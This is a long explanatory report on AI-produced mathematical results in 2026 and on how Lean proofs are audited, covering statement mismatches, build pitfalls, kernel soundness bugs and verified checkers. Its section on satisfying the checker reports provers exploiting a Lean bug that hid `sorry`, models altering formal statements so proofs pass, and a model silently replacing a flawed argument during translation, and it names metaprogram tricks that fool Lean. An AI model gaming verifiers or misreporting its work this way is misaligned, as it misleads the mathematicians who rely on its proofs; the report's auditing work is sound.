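In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The conjecture holds that if a polynomial function from a space to itself has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the function has a polynomial inverse. A computer algebra program can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the function sends two different points to the same place.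 Checking was easy without a proof assistant, and had been for as long as such programs have existed.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, its next family of models. *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a 249-page collection of manuscripts and a Lean proof of every result, with no `sorry` placeholders for unproved steps.

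According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model first found the arguments, then people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and finally the model translated each argument into Lean, which confirmed the results. This order matters to whether easy verification speeds up automation, because the account doesn't mention using Lean in the search.

OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per result. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, objects that the cost should also include the failed attempts and part of the model's development. The company called the ten "a selection" and didn't say how many problems Astra had tried. If Astra succeeded about as often as OpenAI's model did in October (372 times in about 4,000, as described below),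 ten successes would have taken about 108 attempts. At $200 per attempt, that comes to about $2,150 per result. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI may have chosen the problems differently.

"Ten problems solved" is also an imprecise count. OpenAI says each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Some entries are complete answers, such as the disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about infinite groups. Others, including those on sphere packing, error-correcting codes and arithmetic circuits, are better bounds on quantities whose exact values are unknown. The entry on extremal graph theory settles two Erdős problems. The release therefore contains fewer than ten solved problems, or more, depending on what one counts.

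### 722 papers in October

In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI put 722 papers on 372 open problems into a public repository, more than any group of referees could have read quickly. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release in the days that followed and report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the problems, or about 234, and special cases for another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of them.

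OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that denominator, which it had not done in August. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company acted partly on the recommendations of an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The company also reported that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

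Leech and colleagues very roughly convert three hours of ChatGPT Pro into $100 to $1,000. If every one of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. That range includes the $10,000 per success that *FrontierMath Erdős* found when each model had one attempt at each problem. The most striking result in the release probably cost far more. It proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, never have a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says that this proof did not come from its standard procedure. (The Riemann hypothesis, which puts the real part at exactly 1/2 for all the zeros that matter, fell in November.)

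The release went far beyond combinatorics and number theory, where AI had done best until then. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science alone. One of the combinatorics papers gives a proof that five colours are not enough for the plane-colouring problem from *FrontierMath Erdős*. If the proof is right, the minimum is six or seven.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372. In notes on the repository, quoted by Fortnow, OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and others had needed repairs, 14 in all, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Four days is little time to find errors in 722 papers, so these numbers are a minimum. Nobody had confirmed by then that the formal statements matched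 the papers' claims.

Some of the results also depend on each other. The version of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper that answers no is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, the proof fails too. Four other papers cite the theorem about the zeta function, which has a Lean proof with a nine-line statement. A formal check matters more for a result that others use than for an isolated one, and a simple percentage doesn't reflect this.

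Suppose 372 of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts were right and the theory section's fallible checker, with its 5% error rates, had sorted them. It would have accepted about 353 right answers and 181 wrong ones, so a third of the published results would be false. Either the sorting was much more accurate than that, or many wrong proofs remain among the 216 or so results without a complete Lean version. Refereeing would be a slow way to find out, because at the rate of First Proof's second round, 722 papers would need more than 550 experts.

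### How unusual the jump was

A large release can consist of problems that few people cared about. Measuring progress on important problems requires ranking open problems by importance without looking at which ones AI has solved.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 fell in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the record for a single year had been four. djbinder counts problems that people solved with heavy help from AI as well as those that AI solved alone.

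The number of mentions is objective and hard to manipulate, but it measures fame rather than importance. It favours problems with distinctive names and problems in large fields. A problem that stayed open until 2026 has also had thirty more years to collect mentions than one solved in 1996, so a list based on total mentions will tend to include too few older successes. Correcting for this could hardly remove the difference between the two periods. At most 31 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is 64 a year, about 70 times as high. Even if the list missed nine out of ten comparable solutions from the earlier period, the recent rate would still be about seven times as high.

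ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models from four families judge which of two problems is more important, then combining the judgments with a statistical model. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 problems among those that OpenAI's October release addresses. But the judges and the solvers are the same kind of system, probably trained on much of the same text. A language model may rate a problem as important because its training text discusses the problem at length, which would also help a model solve it. djbinder's ranking is therefore the better evidence here, though it is cruder.

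djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%, or 78 of 372. This bears on cheap checking because a counterexample is often easy to check without any proof assistant, as in the Jacobian case. If AI succeeded mainly where an answer is easy to confirm by direct calculation, counterexamples should be overrepresented, and they aren't. (The match is imperfect, since some counterexamples need long proofs too, including the one to the unit-distance conjecture.)

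### How much of it a machine had checked

The table sorts five of the year's releases by how the proof first came about and what supported it when it appeared.

| Results | First form of the proof | Support at release |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728, January | Prose | Formal check with Aristotle |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' nine Erdős statements, May | Lean | Lean, all nine |
| Unit-distance disproof, May | Prose | Nine mathematicians |
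| OpenAI's ten results, August | Prose | Lean, all ten |
| OpenAI's 372 problems, October | Apparently prose, with Lean versions added as they became ready | Complete Lean proofs for about 156 |

These total 393 results. An AI system found nine of them (2%) by working directly in Lean. About 167 (42%) began as prose and had a complete formal proof by release. The other 217 or so (55%) had no complete machine check when they appeared.

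These shares depend heavily on which results one includes. Adding the 147 conjectures from the integer-sequence database that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved in Lean would raise the share found in Lean from 2% to 29%. Most of those conjectures had received little attention, whereas specialists had worked on the unit-distance problem for 80 years. A count that gives them equal weight depends as much on how many problems someone chose to give the AI as on what AI can do.

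Even so, the large releases fit badly with the idea that easy formal checking let AI find these proofs. OpenAI's releases grew from ten problems to 372 in about two months, while the share with complete Lean proofs fell from 100% to 42%. If formal checking had limited the number of results, that number could not have grown faster than the number checked. The figures fit better with the view that formal checking now serves to confirm proofs and lags behind finding them. However, OpenAI's model may have learned from Lean's feedback in training, long before it wrote these proofs in prose, and the record of its results can't rule that out.

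### Why the counts can't settle the cause

Only the October release and the trials in the previous section include the number of problems attempted, and the October rate depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had announced a solve rate of 45% before that release, about five times the 9% that its 372 results represent. Companies that publish a success rate also pick the problems, and easier problems raise the rate without any change in the model.

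The number of solved problems on the Erdős site can also rise when already solved problems are added. The site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones when Quanta Magazine's article appeared in August 2026, up from nearly 1,000 problems in total a year earlier. ProofAtlas separates open problems with some special cases solved, which made up 243 of the 500 problems in its 6 October edition, from the 238 that were simply open. Counting the 243 as AI successes, failures or neither is a choice that affects almost half the list.

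Counts also leave out claims that nobody has examined. Bloom describes a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers by people without much mathematical training, who had an AI system produce, check and write up the proof. No human has read these papers, and Bloom expects none will. Some may be right, and checking Lean versions would be the easiest way to find out which.

Some of the people who used to solve these problems have stopped. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no longer any point in trying. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős site to concentrate on other work. People would have solved some of the problems on AI's list within a few years, so the number of AI solutions overstates what AI has added. The overstatement is probably small for the famous problems in djbinder's list, since people had been solving fewer than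 one of those a year.

The effect of better models is hard to separate from the effect of easier checking, because better models made formal checking easier by writing the formal proofs. Astra, for example, both found the ten August results and wrote their formal proofs. The integer-sequence trials held the checker fixed while the models changed, but none of the counts from 2025 and 2026 include the reverse case, in which checking became easier and the models stayed the same.

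## Audits of machine-checked proofs: what a passed check leaves open

When a kernel accepts a Lean proof, it confirms only that the code it received contains a valid proof of one formal statement. In a November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to answer before concluding from this that a theorem is true, especially if an AI system wrote the code: does the formal statement match the claim, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid? At the time, nobody had worked through all four for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

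### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance. With the letters changed, it comes down to this line:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then x^n + y^n is different from z^n. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and when x = y = z = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement, because a proposition only has to be well-formed to compile. Requiring both x and y to be positive makes the statement true. Requiring only x to be positive isn't enough, since 1³ + 0³ = 1³.

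A false statement like this one shows up as soon as somebody tries to prove it. No proof will compile, and an AI prover may well return the counterexample. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the author had tried to repair the line by adding the condition z < x, then x^n alone would be larger than z^n, the statement would have a proof of a few lines, and the kernel would accept it. The file could still have Fermat's name on it, and only a reader who noticed the condition and knew what Fermat claimed would object. Tao warned in February 2026 that errors in a statement can let a proof succeed on a technicality, particularly when an AI system wrote the statement as well as the proof.

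A Lean expert can usually judge a short statement quickly. Checking takes more work when the statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, as with the Hodge conjecture and its 10,000 lines. Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The statement's file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. A reader needs to check only the roughly 5,600 that contain the relevant definitions. These include the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family and are mostly not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

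Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out an entry that is too broad or an extra entry that doesn't belong. Either error would leave the theorem true and perhaps make it easier to prove.

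### The Lean code in OpenAI's October release

Buzzard reports that for around 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. (Buzzard counts theorems, while the 156 results with complete Lean proofs in the previous section were open problems, which had nearly two papers each on average.) One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects that the Lean code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, also doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

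OpenAI never claimed that the code proved these main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete. But readers who see Lean code beside a paper will naturally assume that it covers the main result. The code contains no error, so no program flags the mismatch, and a person has to compare the paper's theorem with the one in the code. For the other 252 or so theorems, the code at least states the main result, but some of its definitions could still be wrong.

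### How often statements are wrong

Several groups have measured misformalization, which means writing a formal statement that doesn't match the intended claim. The rates are high even where people wrote the statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark on which many provers reported their scores. Most of the benchmark's formal problems were also simpler than the originals, so some of those scores were for easier mathematics than they seemed to be.

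Expert review can miss many errors in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that a team formalised by hand and reviewed. When the team then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes, the models found errors in 11 of the 50 formal statements (22%). In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team also reports that the Formal Conjectures library, the source of most of the trials on open problems, had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations by October 2026, against 3,604 statements. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed more than one.

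The rate for AI-written statements is similar. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers judged 47 of 59 faithful, or about 80%. Language-model judges accepted 46 of the 59, and the reviewers also accepted 44 of those. One of the 44 later turned out to be wrong. The original theorem concerned a convergent series, but the formal version used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the natural logarithm of 2, but not absolutely, so a theorem stated with `HasSum` doesn't apply to it. The reviewers missed this requirement, which isn't apparent from the name `HasSum`.

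Other failures are cruder. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author reviewed seven formalizations that had counted as successes and found three unfaithful. In one, the central definition was just the placeholder `sorry`. Another covered only one direction of an "if and only if". In the third, the event whose probability was in question had been made trivial.

People also disagree about what counts as a match, so a measured error rate depends partly on how strict the reader is. *Fyan* (2026) re-examined 300 already labeled statements using one strict criterion and changed 56 of them from consistent with the text to inconsistent. An AI audit built around that criterion still missed 46 inconsistent statements. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), readers chose between "faithful", "partial" and "severe", and initially agreed on 92% of the sample they shared.

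Some of the errors can be found without anyone reading the statement. Suppose a problem has a single numerical answer and the formal statement has a blank for it. If Lean accepts a proof with 3 in the blank and another with 5, the statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for 626 problems, and it flagged 1.8%. That is a minimum for the error rate, because a wrong statement can still have a unique answer. Across all the experiments, two judges at first called 17 of the 225 flagged statements faithful. They reversed all 17 verdicts after being told that two answers had passed and asked to explain why.

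In research mathematics, a reasonable guess is that about one in five unaudited formal statements is wrong, whether written by a person or an AI system. That error rate would be disastrous for the kernel, but it matters less for statements because trying to prove a statement also tests it, as in the Fermat example, and because many of the errors are small and easy to repair once found.

### Does the code compile?

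Checking whether a proof compiles takes no mathematics, but the check can still go wrong. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, calls for a full repository instead of a standalone file. A new version of Lean comes out every month, and code that compiles under one may fail under the next, so the repository has to record which versions it needs.

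The build command normally compiles only the files that the project's main file imports, directly or through other files. If the file with the important theorem isn't among them, the build finishes without errors even though Lean never checked the proof.

After Buzzard's post, *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the mathematics on its own website, Artificial Wasteland. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. But two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean, and eight theorems now depended on an axiom that the site's pages hadn't listed, because Lean had changed how it proves a basic fact about equality. Thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and comes from a minor site, but the kernel checks were the only part of the process in which nothing failed.

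Very large proofs are hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until it compiled, and Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard had also put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because compiling code from an AI system could in theory delete the user's files.

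### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile and state a theorem correctly without proving it. Buzzard's Fermat example only defines a proposition. The Lean community's checklist gives a similar example, in which Lean lets an author define the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, but the definition proves nothing. An author can also use Lean's flexible notation to redefine the natural numbers or addition, so that a line that looks like Fermat's theorem means something else. An author can also declare a new axiom, even a false one, and derive the theorem from it.

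The command `#print axioms` exposes extra axioms and unfilled `sorry`s if the code hasn't interfered with Lean itself. Authors can write metaprograms, such as tactics, which run while Lean compiles a file and build parts of the code. A malicious metaprogram can use the same access to fool Lean. Niels Voss lists earlier tricks in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to prove False, the proposition that is never true, and `#print axioms` didn't detect the trick. A few weeks later Mario Carneiro found another way, through `native_decide`, a tactic that answers a question by running compiled code and trusting the result. Harmonic's proofs at the 2025 olympiad used `native_decide`, and Kim Morrison, a Lean expert, had to review each use by hand before concluding that they were fine.

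Lean's developers built Comparator, the checker that *FrontierMath Erdős* used, for proofs from sources the reader has no reason to trust. It takes two files. The challenge file, which comes from a person the reader trusts, contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solution file repeats the statement and adds a proof. Comparator confirms that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the reader can rely on the result only if they control, or have reason to trust, everything the challenge file imports and have not compiled the solution file beforehand.

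The Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed. Running it takes no mathematical knowledge. But someone has to write the challenge file, and if the statement in that file is wrong, Comparator will still compare the proof with it.

### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

A prover that trains on Lean's verdicts will learn whatever gets its proofs accepted. In April 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs in DeepSeek's report on its second prover, which reached 88.9% on miniF2F, were false. They used a bug in a version of Lean from the previous year. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal, but in some cases where the search failed, this version closed the goal with a hidden `sorry` and gave no warning. `#print axioms` would have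 revealed the `sorry`. A model can learn to exploit such a bug without intending to cheat, because training tends to reinforce false proofs that Lean accepts, even if they are rare.

A cruder shortcut is to change the formal statement being proved. The paper that introduced the two-answer test excluded ordinary prover models from one experiment because they frequently did this. Comparing the submission with a trusted challenge file stops it, which is why DeepMind ran SafeVerify on its agent's proofs.

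An AI system can also pass the check without doing the job if it changes a proof while translating it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Because the code compiled, a careless user would conclude that the original argument was sound.

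Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how an AI system usually produces a Lean version. The system drafts a translation, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the result. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper's argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the function it was computed from. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma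 with m + 4 derivatives in other work can't cite the Lean code for it and has to check the paper's proof by hand.

They also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem computers can't solve in general. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the result concerns a program that would have to work on every possible text, including texts whose meaning depends on unsolved problems, and human translators couldn't do that either.

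### Is the proof valid?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`s. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. A bug in Lean's kernel caused it to accept the disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the failure.

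Lean's users define new types of object by listing the ways to build them. A tree, for example, can be a label together with a list of smaller trees. When a type appears inside another type, as the tree type does inside the list type, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition to handle it. If the original definition had a parameter that it never used, the parameter disappeared at this stage, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. A malformed expression in that position led to a proof of False. Everything follows from a false proposition, so Kumar could have "proved" any theorem.

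Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Worryingly, nanoda, the main independent kernel, had accepted the proof too. Nanoda did check the neglected position, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug that let the malformed expression through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

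People found more bugs once they started looking with AI. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the August release notes in the Lean Language Reference, lists five soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept a false theorem, and one further possible case. Two of the five, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, could get a false proof past Comparator unless the user had also turned on an external checker. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, all found by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of these false proofs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean's blue check marks beside a bogus proof of a few lines, which exploited a memory error outside the kernel's logic, in the function that extracts part of a text.

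Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsh conclusion from the Collatz case. Lean stores a complete proof term for every proof, which uses a lot of memory, and a main reason for doing so is to let a second program check the proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura could point to some, since nanoda had rejected the false proofs from the other bugs that OpenAI helped find that summer. But researchers had gone looking for those bugs, and nobody had believed the false proofs before nanoda rejected them. De Moura's better argument is that it took two separate bugs to get a false proof past both kernels.

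None of this is a reason to doubt ordinary mathematics in Lean. The known kernel bugs needed deliberately constructed input that a person writing a normal proof would never produce. They matter for proofs from a source with a reason to cheat, such as a model that trains on the kernel's verdicts. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without explicit instructions. That seems to conflict with DeepSeek's false proofs unless it covers only deliberate attacks, which seems to be what Breitner means.

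### A checker with a proof of its own

Breitner, who works on Lean at Lean FRO, thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. The first attempt was a program that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The second, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever check. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision.

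The theorem about con-leche is that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each of them as a statement about sets, so that every accepted theorem comes out true. False isn't true in any model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The theorem assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, which nearly all mathematicians take for granted.

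*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche rechecks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and uses fewer instructions than the official kernel. One remaining weakness is that the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument partly circular, though a bug in the official kernel would do harm only if that proof happened to exploit it. Another is that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then proved in Lean that the translation follows the same algorithm. Since October, users have been able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others using a single command. In November, Lean's community used con-leche on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

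Size is now a greater worry than soundness. If checking time grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would need about 9 minutes for the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof and about 11 hours for a library of a billion lines, which some people in the Lean community have begun to propose. That would still take little compute, but de Moura warns that the present method, which exports the whole project and checks it from the beginning, doesn't scale to libraries of that size. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the external check of the Fermat proof already needed four patches to nanoda, although none changed the logical rules.

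### What an expert still has to read

Answering three of Buzzard's questions now takes computing time and some familiarity with Lean, but no knowledge of the theorem. A person can compile the proof, compare it with a trusted statement and recheck it with several kernels. Checking that the formal statement matches the claim still takes someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics, and few people do. Elliot Glazer remarks in Rute's thread that the best advice now available to a referee of a paper with one technical lemma in Lean is to consult a Lean expert.

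The amount of reading this takes varies enormously. If an expert can examine one line of definitions a minute, at $100 an hour, the Fermat statement takes a few minutes. The 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups take about 93 hours and cost $9,300, and the Hodge conjecture takes 167 hours and costs $16,700. The reading speed is invented, but these costs are comparable to what OpenAI may have spent to find each full solution in October, so reading a statement that depends on this many definitions could cost as much as finding a proof.

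Auditing a theorem should take less work in fields where Mathlib already has the definitions. Mathlib also contains statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have checked. Many people check the statements of famous conjectures. Timothy Chow, in the same thread, thinks it is much harder to confirm that a formal statement matches an ordinary lemma in a preprint, and most theorems are more like that lemma. AI audits help with this. For example, they found errors in the Annals statements that expert reviewers had missed, but *Fyan*'s audit shows that they can't yet replace a human reader.

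The total review work is probably still growing, because AI systems now write definitions faster than people review them. Tau Ceti, at more than 3 million lines, is already larger than Mathlib. Avigad and colleagues, including several people who built Mathlib, support a large effort to formalize mathematics but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think that rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. A faulty definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it, and the kernel will still accept the proofs.

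## Case records: what large formal proofs cost to write and to check

In 2005 the proof-assistant specialists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook takes about a week of full-time work. The September 2026 blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* applies this estimate to OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. If a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, formalising the paper would take 40 hours × 20 × 166 pages = 132,800 hours, or about 66 years for one person. OpenAI produced its Lean version in 17 hours.

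The saving in money was probably much smaller. One reader of the post put the cost of the computing at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source. At an assumed $100 an hour, 132,800 hours of mathematicians' work would cost about $13 million, so on these figures AI wrote the formal proof for roughly a tenth of what mathematicians would have cost.

### Six formal proofs

Checking a finished formal proof was always cheap. What has changed is the cost of writing one.

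The table below gives six cases. Thomas Hales made the estimate for the Kepler conjecture, and Georges Gonthier's team reported the figure for the odd order theorem (every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into commutative pieces). Terence Tao reported the time for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, which concerns sets whose pairs of elements have unusually few different sums. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* is the source for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which tested Lean on a difficult new theorem by Peter Scholze. The sphere-packing entry comes from Avigad and colleagues, and the last entry comes from Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

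| Theorem | Formal proof finished | Who wrote it | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 2012 | Gonthier's team | Six years |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | Hales's team | About 20 work-years |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, hardest part | May 2021 | About a dozen volunteers | Just under six months |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem | December 2023 | Volunteers led by Tao | About three weeks |
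| Sphere packing in higher dimensions | February 2026 | An AI system from the company Math, Inc. | AI took over a project that people had begun |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | Dozens of Claude agents | 11 days |

The last column mixes working time with elapsed time, and the theorems differ greatly in length, so the comparison is rough. The Liquid Tensor Experiment allows a better comparison, between the time taken to find a proof and the time taken to formalise it. Scholze worked out the argument in his head within a week in July 2019, but it had so many interacting parts that he wasn't sure it was right. Johan Commelin, who led the Lean project, split the proof into lemmas and posted them on the Lean community's forum, where volunteers took the ones that suited them. One graduate student spent a week on a single lemma. The group took from December 2020 to 29 May 2021 to formalise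 the part that Scholze doubted most. Lean compiled the file when Commelin typed the last line, which confirmed that this part was correct.

Tao's project took only three weeks, at a time when AI could write little Lean. Mathlib had grown far larger by then, and according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tao attracted many volunteers because he is so famous. The theorem also has a much shorter proof than the odd order theorem. So part of the drop in the effort needed to write formal proofs came from better libraries and better organisation rather than from AI.

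The sphere-packing case shows that a proof Lean accepts may still be of little use to others. Avigad and colleagues accuse Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The original team continued with the eight-dimensional result and found that Math, Inc.'s AI-written code was more trouble to clean up than it was worth, so they threw it away and rewrote the proof, with a good deal of help from AI. The work needed to produce a formal proof that others can build on has therefore fallen less than the table suggests.

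### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematicians spent a great deal of time checking prose proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first year after a large prize was announced in 1908, 621 wrong proofs appeared. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof that looked right. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, with Richard Taylor's help at the end. The published proof is 129 pages long.

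Since 2024 Kevin Buzzard has led a community project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he has a five-year grant for the work. In August 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, and a small team had Claude work on the same theorem, using an older approach close to Wiles's own.

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team had more success after moving the agents to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements, each linked to the lemmas it relies on. An agent picks an open statement and may assume the lemmas below it, while other agents prove those. Dozens of agents could then work in parallel, since none of them had to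 read another's proof before using the result. The volunteers on the Liquid Tensor Experiment had divided their work in much the same way. Easy checking therefore also helps with coordination, because many workers can build one long argument together without having to trust each other.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, covers 7 to 17 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, of which 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally set a priority or offered encouragement. The agents also started from other people's work, including Mathlib and 106 files that they adapted from Buzzard's project and one other.

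Lean rejects a wrong proof at once, but it doesn't flag a false lemma before an agent tries to prove it. An agent can waste a great deal of work trying to prove a false lemma, because failing to find a proof looks the same whether the lemma is false or merely hard. So other agents usually reviewed a statement to see if it was true before any agent worked on it.

These reviews were fallible. An hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The mistake was cancelling a multiplication where that isn't allowed. On a clock, for example, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6, but 3 and 9 are different hours. The approving agent rechecked its reasoning and agreed that the lemma was false. The reviewers were language models, and Lean remained as a safeguard against their errors.

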